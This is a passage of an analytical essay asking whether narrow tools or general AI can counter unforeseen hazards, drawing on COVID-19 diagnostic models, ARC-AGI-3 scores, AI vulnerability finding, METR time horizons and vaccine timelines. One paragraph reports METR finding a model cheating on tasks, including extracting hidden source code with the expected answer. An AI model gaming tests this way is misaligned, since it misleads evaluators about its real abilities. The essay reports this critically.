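The COVID-19 pandemic produced a well-documented failure of narrow AI against a new threat. In 2020 researchers rushed to build machine-learning models to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans or predict which patients would become seriously ill. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper between 1 January and 3 October that described such a model based on chest images. They found 319 relevant papers and excluded those that explained their methods too poorly to be reproduced. That left 61 papers, or 62 in the published version (2021), none of which described a model fit for clinical use.

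Many of the papers reported excellent results, with accuracies of up to 99%. But 54 of the 61 had a high risk of bias in their choice of patients, inputs, definition of the outcome or analysis, and the other seven had an unclear risk. An especially common mistake, made in sixteen papers, was to take the comparison patients, who had ordinary pneumonia, from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model trained on those images and on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 could score well just by telling children from adults.

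Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which another team removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify almost perfectly which collection an image came from, and could even "diagnose" COVID-19 better than chance. Some public collections were what the review calls Frankenstein datasets, assembled from other collections and released under new names. Researchers who used them could end up testing a model on its own training images. In 47 of the 61 papers, researchers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

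Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed a wider range of models, including some based on symptoms and blood tests, and updated the review as new papers appeared. Their April 2020 update covered 66 models, 47 of them diagnostic, and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. The final version, published in 2022, covered 731 new models and tests of existing ones. They no longer analysed the 125 diagnostic entries, because laboratory tests for the virus had become widely available. Of the 606 prognostic entries, 545 had a high risk of bias, 32 an unclear risk and 29 a low risk. The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 408 entries. The median model was built from the records of 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict.

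This record is weaker evidence about step 2 than it seems. A direct test of the premise would try a tool built for one threat against another, but these researchers built their models for COVID-19. Much of the failure was ordinary bad practice. Wynants and colleagues found that 151 of the 606 entries had problems only in their statistical analysis, which the reviewers thought a better analysis would have avoided. General intelligence also didn't stop people from choosing the X-rays of children.

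Some of the trouble came from the novelty of the disease. There were few patients to learn from at first, so any method that needs thousands of examples will be late for a new threat. Eight of the 13 models meant for the general population predicted a proxy outcome, such as admission to hospital with other lung infections. The narrowness of the models made matters worse. A radiologist would quickly notice that half the patients were small children, but a model trained only to sort X-rays into two groups has no basis for rejecting age as a clue.

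The final review also contains some evidence against step 2. Before the pandemic, hospital staff in the United Kingdom used NEWS2, a simple score whose designers knew nothing about the new coronavirus. It adds up points for a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and alertness. Wynants and colleagues found only one study with a low risk of bias that tested existing models on new patients. In that study, NEWS2 and a model developed for COVID-19 best predicted which patients would deteriorate. Two of the eight COVID-19 models that the reviewers singled out as adequate were extensions of NEWS2.

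The study covered 411 patients at a single British centre, and none of the scores was very accurate. They ranged from 0.56 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Still, the result makes sense, because a failing body shows much the same signs whatever the disease, so a score based on those signs can be useful for a disease its designers had never heard of.

### What a narrow defence has to know in advance

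NEWS2 suggests a better way to test step 2, which is to ask what the designers of each kind of defence must know before a threat arrives. Narrow defences fall into roughly four kinds:

| Kind of defence | Examples | What its designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisers of listed threats | Virus signatures in antivirus software, the influenza test | The threat itself, or a close relative |
| Detectors of departures from normal | Monitoring of card payments or network traffic | What normal activity looks like |
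| Hazard-agnostic protections | Air filters, food reserves | How harm reaches people |
| Blind variation with selection | The adaptive immune system | How to tell a successful response from a failure |

**Tools that recognise listed threats** behave as step 2 says. Antivirus software searches files for signatures, which are short patterns of code from known malicious programs. An analyst needs a copy of a program before its signature can be written, so the first victims get no protection. A criminal can also rewrite the code so that it does the same damage without matching. A signature taken from code that a family of malicious programs shares may catch a new member of that family. Similarly, a laboratory test for a genetic sequence common to a group of biological viruses may detect a new virus in that group. Such tools are limited to this kind of local generalization.

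**Detectors of departures from normal** need no description of the threat. A bank can learn how a customer usually spends and question a payment that doesn't fit, even if nobody has seen that kind of fraud before. But when threats are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one event in 100,000 on a computer network is hostile, and a detector raises an alarm for 99% of hostile events and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million events, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms for 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless events, so only about 1 in 1,000 alarms is real.

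The share of alarms that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of events that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When hostile events are rare and false alarms far outnumber real ones, this is close to dp/f. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% therefore makes almost no difference. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 1 in 100,000.

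Checking 100,000 alarms at a minute each would take a person nearly 1,700 hours. Additional narrow tools can do much of this work without general intelligence. If a second detector with the same error rates checks every alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 1 in 11 of the remaining alarms is real. After a third independent check, about 9 in 10 are. Independence is hard to achieve, because something unusual but innocent, such as a holiday rush, may set off all three detectors.

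A larger share of alarms are also real as an attack or an epidemic grows. If one event in 1,000 is hostile, about 1 in 11 alarms from even the single detector is real. But waiting for the threat to become more common delays the response. A patient attacker can also escape detection by behaving normally, or by changing so slowly that the detector starts to classify the attack as normal. Detection also depends on the designers having chosen to measure something that the threat disturbs, and an alarm doesn't identify the danger or a way to stop it.

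**Hazard-agnostic protections** avoid most of these problems because they don't have to distinguish a threat from anything else. An air filter traps whatever particles reach its fibres. In Ashby's terms, the filter and a full granary buffer against disturbances instead of responding to each one separately. People can also change their behaviour without knowing the cause of an illness. American cities closed schools and theatres in 1918, before anyone had identified the influenza virus.

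Memory-safe programming languages do something similar for software. In older languages such as C, a faulty program may write data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can use this to take control of the computer. A memory-safe language prevents that mistake, either by rejecting the faulty program or by checking each use of memory as the program runs. It blocks every attack that relies on the mistake, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

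The untargeted sequencing that Ord favours can find a virus that no existing test detects, because the laboratory looks for any genetic sequence spreading quickly, for instance in sewage. But the sequencing only gives a warning, and somebody still has to act on it.

These protections rely on a list of the ways threats do harm, which is shorter and easier to make than a list of the threats themselves. The possible causes of famine may be endless, but all of them deprive people of food. However, each protection works only against its own route to harm. Filters do nothing about contaminated water, and a memory-safe language does nothing about a stolen password. A six-month food reserve does not cover a longer famine. Sequencing depends on natural enzymes, which probably could not read the genetic material of mirror bacteria. Human enemies are a particular problem because they can look for an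 unprotected route. A hazard that harms people in an entirely new way would also get past all these protections.

**Blind variation with selection** comes closest to handling open-ended novelty without understanding it. The best example is the adaptive immune system, the part of the body's defences that learns from infections. It works as follows:

1. White blood cells called B cells and T cells each carry a receptor that can stick to molecules of a particular shape. As a cell develops, it cuts and rejoins pieces of its receptor genes at random, so the body ends up with an enormous variety of receptors.
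2. The body destroys or disables most of the cells whose receptors stick strongly to its own tissues.
3. When a new germ enters, a few of the remaining cells happen to have receptors that fit some part of it.
4. Those cells multiply, usually after further signals confirm that something is wrong. Some T cells kill infected cells, while B cells release copies of their receptors, called antibodies, which stick to the germ.
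5. As B cells multiply, their receptor genes mutate. Cells whose receptors fit better tend to survive and multiply further, so the antibodies improve.
6. Some of the successful cells remain after the infection and respond faster if the same germ returns.

No part of the immune system has to work out what the germ is. The immune system can even make antibodies to chemicals that did not exist until chemists made them, provided the chemicals are attached to a suitable protein. If evolution counts as the developer, this is developer-aware generalization in Chollet's sense. Yet the immune system is narrow, because it can only find and attack molecules and the cells that carry them.

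The immune system also fails often. Its first response to a pathogen usually takes one to two weeks, and some infections kill sooner. Tetanus toxin is so potent that a lethal amount may be too small to produce immunity. HIV mutates quickly and destroys the T cells that help organise the response. In autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, and in allergies it reacts to something harmless. Mirror bacteria might largely escape it, because the body's enzymes would struggle to cut mirror-image proteins into the fragments that T cells recognise.

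Engineers use the same principle when they feed a program random inputs to find faults, as do chemists when they test thousands of compounds against a germ. It works when trials use few resources and failures show up quickly. The immune system can waste millions of cells for each useful one, but a civilisation can't test millions of responses to a catastrophe if it may not survive a second one.

Step 2 is therefore true of recognisers but not of narrow tools in general. Designers always have to specify something in advance, such as the normal state of a network, the route a germ takes or a test of whether a response has worked, but they don't have to foresee the particular hazard. This leaves fewer hazards for general intelligence to deal with than the argument implies: those that look normal until it is too late, arrive by an unprotected route or do their damage before trial and error can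 find an answer. In each case, general intelligence would still need the means to act.

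## How well do general AI systems cope with what they have never met?

The argument relies on a general AI being able to work out unfamiliar problems in time to counter the hazards that get past narrow defences. Tests in 2026 have produced much evidence about whether existing systems can do this. Some AI researchers, however, think that nothing is truly general, including the human mind.

### The dispute over the word "general"

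In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is specialised. In their view, evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and planning, and people feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He may be the best human player in history, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other people.

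Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had rejected this view in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains have this ability. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither ability, because a person with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

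Neither standard suits a defender very well. Hassabis's standard allows a system "enough time", which ignores the limit that matters most in an emergency, so a system that meets it may be no help in an epidemic. Goldfeder and colleagues ask for more than any defender needs, since most possible problems will never threaten anyone. For this argument, a system is general enough if it can take on new kinds of task. A person who learns to drive, then to sail and then to keep accounts meets that standard, even if she plays chess badly.

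Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any human task and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. Although the name is new, this is almost exactly the ability that defence would need if the argument from unforeseen hazards is right.

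The remaining disagreement is about design. Goldfeder and colleagues do not want the AI that folds proteins to fold laundry as well, and they expect a collection of specialists to give the best results. That is sensible advice for known tasks, but when a hazard is new, the right specialist does not exist yet. How well the collection copes then depends on whatever builds that specialist.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

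Goldfeder and colleagues support their preference for specialists with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as the claim that no general-purpose method works best for every problem, but the actual theorem is stronger and more surprising.

Take a finite list of options and a finite set of scores that an option can receive. A problem is any assignment of scores to the options. A search method tries the options one at a time, never repeats one, and may use the scores it has seen to choose what to try next. For any two methods A and B, and any number of trials m, the theorem states that

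Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where d is any particular sequence of scores and both sums run over every possible problem f. In other words, if all problems are equally likely, every method has the same chance of seeing any given run of good or bad scores.

Suppose a hospital has four drugs that might treat a new disease, and each one either works or fails. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible problems. If all 16 are equally likely, the failure of the first drug doesn't change the odds for the other three. Whatever order the doctors choose, they have a 3 in 4 chance that at least one of the first two drugs they try will work, so an expert chemist does no better than someone who picks at random.

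Now suppose that the first two drugs are close chemical relatives that always work or fail together, and so are the last two. Only four of the 16 problems remain. Knowing some chemistry now helps, because a doctor who tries the first drug and then the second has a 1 in 2 chance of success, while one who moves on to the third drug after a failure has a 3 in 4 chance.

Real hazards are much more like the second case. In most of the problems that the theorem averages over, similar causes have unrelated effects, so there is no pattern to learn. The methods also perform equally well on a smaller set of problems if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another, equally likely problem in the set. Nobody expects drug effects to be shuffled like that. A new virus still has genes and has to get into cells, so a system that knows a lot of biology already knows something useful about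 viruses it has never met.

The theorem does not favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible problems, a specialist does exactly as well as a generalist or random guessing. Specialists do better when their built-in assumptions fit the problem, but someone has to know the problem to choose those assumptions. The designers of the influenza test knew what problem they were designing for, whereas nobody has that knowledge of an unforeseen hazard.

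Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument from limited resources. A system that spreads its effort over an unlimited number of tasks has almost nothing for each. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them, because they share the same limited capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well partly because its designers concentrated on that one task. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, so how much breadth harms performance has to be measured.

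According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 recently scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. It beat most of the AI systems that engineers had built to control robots. These results are the company's own claim, and a simulated robot is easier to manage than a real one, but the model's breadth does not seem to have hurt its performance much on this test.

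### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of how AI systems handle the unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, describes the test's design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It is a set of small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but receives no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

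An AI scores well by finishing levels in few moves, and later levels count for more. If a typical successful human takes h moves to finish a level and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a small bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes 20 moves where the human took 10 therefore scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, and many people failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public demonstration games. The best verified scores on games that the foundation keeps back from developers have risen very quickly:

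| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% |

Narrow systems led general ones on the ARC-AGI-3 games at first, but a general model later overtook them. A small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture won a preview contest in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%. A few months later, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) described a purpose-built method that kept a map of the positions it had reached. It easily beat the leading language models, which had scored 0% on the preview games. By September 2026 a general model, GPT-6 Astra, was completing nearly all of the benchmark. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*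 that Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. As it played, Astra wrote itself notes on the rules in a shorthand it made up for each game.

The two September scores come from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each position, keeps its records and passes on its moves. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain so that every company's models compete on equal terms. With it, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. OpenAI found that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move with this harness and had to work the game out again. Once the record of the game grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The provider's harness preserves the reasoning and summarises long records.

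Neither of these features includes any information about the games, so the higher score is the better guide to whether Astra can learn something new. A person who forgot her own reasoning after every move would also do badly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. But memory explains only part of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and scored just 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, so Astra must also be a much better player.

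The 99.9% would mean little if the harness contained a strategy for the games. In the foundation's early trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, and the same doubt applies until someone else checks that figure. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers have also complained that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

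Familiarity with the format is harder to rule out. The foundation suspects that developers' models had absorbed its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. A company can also generate many imitation puzzles and train on them. The format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public for over a year when Astra took the test. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on imitations, and the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Still, Astra may have faced new games in a familiar kind of test, which is easier than facing a new kind of test.

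Real hazards differ from these games in more important ways. Each game has fixed rules, a small set of moves and a solution that at least two people have already found. The player can undo mistakes. The player can also take any amount of time over a move, so a high score doesn't measure whether a machine would be fast enough, and speed is the part of step 4 that supports agents. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

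### Unknown flaws in software

Searching for software flaws is much closer to real defence. An undiscovered flaw is an unforeseen hazard in a modest sense, because the people responsible for the program know that such flaws exist but can't describe this one. The usual narrow tool is a fuzzer, which tests a program with random inputs.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automatic systems that searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems were narrow in purpose, but they combined fuzzers and other conventional tools with general language models. The contest is therefore good evidence that the combination works, but it provides little evidence of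 how much each part contributed.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. The company said it had not trained the model specifically to find flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. One flaw had been in FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

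A count of flaws means little without a count of false alarms. Anthropic asked specialists to check 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate for everything the model flagged. More recently, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the web browser Firefox during testing. To compare it with a fuzzer, we would need to know how many of its reports were wrong and what a fuzzer would have found for the same money.

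False alarms do less harm in the search for software flaws than in most kinds of defence. If a model predicts that an input will crash a program, another program can test it, so people need to review only the predictions that prove correct. Flaws that do not cause a crash are harder to confirm, because someone has to decide whether the program was meant to behave that way.

General models have found software flaws that narrow tools missed, which supports the argument for general intelligence. But most of these flaws are new examples of mistakes that programmers have made for decades, and the models were trained on an enormous amount of code and many descriptions of such mistakes. A hazard unlike anything in the written record would be a harder test.

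### Open-ended research

Understanding a new hazard would be more like scientific research, where nobody supplies the right question or a quick way to check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers reviewed and rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

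Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and human researchers also get many rejections. The pattern is plausible, though, because OpenAI's staff describe the same division of labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report from November, summarised what they had told the company. They said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although agents helped to carry them out. They also thought they were better than the agents at choosing which ideas were worth testing. One researcher agreed but doubted this would last long, and another said an agent had suggested important ideas.

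Agents can greatly speed up research without choosing its direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. If the same were true of research on a new disease, agents could shorten the response considerably while people still decided what to investigate. That would support the argument's weak conclusion, that general intelligence has to be available somewhere, more than its strong one.

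### Why reliability matters

A defender also needs to know how often a system fails. METR measures this with time horizons. It finds out how long software tasks take a skilled person, then works out the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%.

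An 80% success rate would be poor for a flood barrier. METR assumes that the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length, and its two figures for GPT-5 imply a power of about 0.8. On that assumption, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person at most about half a minute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the two figures, and newer models can do much longer tasks. But if any system's success rate declines gradually with task length, the tasks it can do nearly every time will be much shorter than those it can do half the time.

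Goldfeder and colleagues offer one reason for this decline. If a system has a chance e of making a mistake at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% for 100 steps. If accumulated errors were the only cause of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth, so the model must have failed at short tasks more often than accumulated errors alone would explain. This is probably because some kinds of task were beyond it, however short.

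The same unevenness appears in real work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when staff asked them to monitor a model's training, but only 25% of the time when they had to write code for running a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a milder version in published tests, where Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering. This is a problem for defenders because nobody can say beforehand whether an unforeseen hazard will call for something the system does well.

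OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures like these are far below what forecasters expected from METR's measurements, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy. The difference matters here because dealing with unforeseen hazards is especially messy work. The trend is still steeply upward, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is becoming harder to measure.

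Cheating is one reason the abilities of general AI systems are hard to measure. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A defender who relied on such a system's test scores would overestimate how well it solves problems.

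An unreliable system can still be useful if people can check its answers. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts have about a 95% chance of including a success. But the attempts may all fail for the same reason, and somebody has to recognise the one that worked. That takes seconds for a software flaw, but a new drug needs a trial on patients, which may last months even if the agent designed the drug in an afternoon.

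## How quickly can narrow systems be rebuilt for a new threat?

The influenza test that misses a new coronavirus runs on a laboratory machine that can detect almost any virus. Only a few short pieces of synthetic DNA, which match influenza's genes, make the test specific to influenza, and a technician can swap in others. This is an example of retooling, or changing a narrow system to handle a threat it was not built for. If people can retool their defences before the harm becomes intolerable, it matters much less that nobody foresaw the threat. Whether this reply to the argument works depends on what does the retooling and how long it takes.

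### A workshop instead of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of how AI could do the retooling. Drexler starts from current practice, in which companies develop AI systems that each provide a service, such as translating text or steering a car. Developing these systems also consists of tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could eventually do almost anything people want done, including developing new services.

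A request for a new system would go through the usual stages of engineering. Some services would work out what the client wants and ask about anything unclear. Others would propose designs, build them, look for faults, test the result and upgrade it after release. The finished system would do one bounded job and would not contain the services that built it. A translation program, for instance, does not need to be able to develop other AI systems.

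Drexler writes about AI in general, but his idea applies easily to defence. A civilisation could maintain the ability to build new narrow tools as threats appear, without keeping a general agent permanently on guard.

One objection is that a workshop able to make a tool for any threat is itself general. Drexler agrees. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and says the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services means effectively the same as the "general" in AGI. He therefore accepts the argument's weak conclusion and denies only that general intelligence has to belong to an agent. In his model, many services together provide it as "a pool of functionality".

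In the workshop, people can compare rival designs, have independent systems criticise them and test each product before anyone uses it. An AGI agent is usually pictured as both the developer and the product, changing itself while it pursues goals in the world, so there is no obvious point at which to stop and inspect it.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that generality and agency will remain so clearly separate. Many complex tasks do not divide into parts with clear boundaries. Even if every service is bounded, something has to combine the services for each new task, and that takes a broad understanding of the world. A system that plans over long periods and directs powerful services could closely resemble the agent Drexler hopes to avoid. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that this overseer could also consist of bounded services, and he thinks they really disagree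 about how well such an arrangement would compete with a single agent.

Ngo also argues that a single system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. This objection matters most in an emergency, when retraining delays the response.

Another worry is that people will build agents whether or not they need them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Bostrom and the writer Gwern worry that a specialised tool becomes more useful with every task it takes on, so competing organisations may be unable to resist making it general and letting it act. Drexler himself sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he accepts that the workshop could also be used to build AGI agents. His model shows that a civilisation could have general retooling without a general agent, but it gives little assurance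 that this will happen.

Since 2019, companies have shifted to training one broad language model and adapting it to many jobs, which undercuts Drexler's claim that building general ability into a single system is the harder route. But the distinction he drew still applies. A language model that writes a new malware detector on request is general, but the detector is narrow, and a person can decide whether to install it. This meets a defender's needs only if the whole process finishes in time.

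### How much time a defender has

Response latency, the delay before a working countermeasure is in use, has six stages:

1. **Noticing** that something is wrong.
2. **Explaining** what is causing it.
3. **Designing** a countermeasure.
4. **Testing** whether the countermeasure works and is safe.
5. **Producing** enough of it.
6. **Deploying** it where people need it.

The stages can overlap. For example, a manufacturer can start production before the tests are complete if somebody is willing to lose the money should the product fail. Software takes almost no time to produce because it only has to be copied.

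The time available depends on how fast the hazard grows. Suppose people notice a disease when there are n cases, the harm becomes intolerable at N cases, and the number doubles every D days. The time available is

D × log₂(N/n)

If n is 100 and N is one million, the number of cases can double 13.3 times before the harm is intolerable. That gives defenders 66 days if cases double every 5 days and 133 days if they double every 10. A response that takes 100 days would therefore come too late for the faster disease, which would have reached about 105 million cases by then, but in time for the slower one, which would have reached about 102,000.

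| Cases when people notice | Days available if cases double every 5 days | Days available if cases double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 199 |
| 100 | 66 | 133 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 66 |

Slowing the spread of the faster disease would help more than noticing it sooner. If doctors recognised the very first case, they would gain only 33 days, and the 100-day response would still arrive a few hours late. If closing schools and wearing masks stretched the doubling time from 5 days to 10, defenders who noticed the disease at 100 cases would gain 66 days. Measures that don't require understanding the disease can therefore give defenders the time they need to retool.

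The formula assumes steady growth, but real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune. It also assumes that a countermeasure works fully as soon as it arrives, but a vaccine takes weeks to protect anyone. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to which responses might work.

### The test and the vaccine for COVID-19

COVID-19 led to two famous feats of retooling, a laboratory test and an mRNA vaccine. They took very different lengths of time:

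| Date | Event | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | −10 |
| 7 January 2020 | Chinese authorities announce a new coronavirus as the cause | −3 |
| 10 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | WHO receives a protocol for a test | 3 |
| 13 January | Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 3 |
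| 16 March | The first volunteer receives the vaccine | 66 |
| 27 July | The final, large trial begins | 199 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise the vaccine for emergency use | 343 |

Corman, Landt and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR*, explain that they produced the test quickly by starting before the genome was public. Social media reports mentioned a virus resembling SARS, so the researchers assumed that the new virus was related to the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. They downloaded 729 genetic sequences from SARS-related viruses, removed duplicates and artificial sequences, and used the remaining 375 to design possible tests. When the genome appeared, they chose the three designs that matched it best.

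The team had no sample of the new virus, so they checked the tests on the old SARS virus and on synthetic copies of the new virus's genes. The first version of the protocol included results from 75 patient samples. By the time the paper came out on 23 January, the team had tried the two main tests on 297 samples from patients with other respiratory infections. Four gave a weak signal at first, but none did when the team retested them.

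This is strong evidence for the first reply. The tool stayed just as narrow, and adapting it took three days. But the speed came from earlier work. Corman and colleagues credit about 15 years of research on related viruses in animals, and they note that designing a test for SARS itself in 2003 was much harder. Laboratories also already had the machines. And people had to guess from scattered reports that the new disease was related to SARS, which no influenza test could have shown.

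Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was also a retooled product. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. A company can target a different virus by changing the instructions. According to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours.

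Those 36 hours were less than half a percent of the 343 days between the genome and the authorisation. Preparing for the first injection took most of the first 66 days, and human trials and regulatory review took the other 277. If a machine had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have had it about two days sooner. When cases are doubling every five days, a two-day gain means about 24% fewer cases at the moment the countermeasure arrives. Saving two days at any other stage would have the same effect, and the other stages offer far more time to save.

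Vaccine testing is hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for some volunteers to fall ill. Short of infecting people on purpose, they can't shorten that wait, however well they reason. In the final trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. By the main analysis, 196 had caught the disease, 185 of them in the placebo group.

General AI could speed up more than the design stage, since people also have to think when they plan trials, write applications and study results. If thinking takes up a share s of the response and a machine does it k times faster, the response shrinks to (1 − s + s/k) of its former length. If thinking took up a third of the 343 days, which is a generous estimate, and AI made it ten times faster, the response would still have taken 240 days. To shorten it much further, AI would have to predict a vaccine's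 effects so reliably that regulators could accept smaller trials.

The 36 hours also exclude years of earlier human thinking. Work on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. If a hazard had no known relatives, people might spend most of the response working out what to design, and a more capable thinker would then save a lot of time.

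Testing goes faster when a new product closely resembles an old one. CEPI says that when Moderna updated its vaccine for the omicron variant, it took nine weeks (63 days) to go from changing the strain to winning approval. The faster disease in the example allows 66 days, which would leave only three for producing and delivering the doses.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have safe, effective and accessible tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds much of the work on vaccines. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress, judged in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas".

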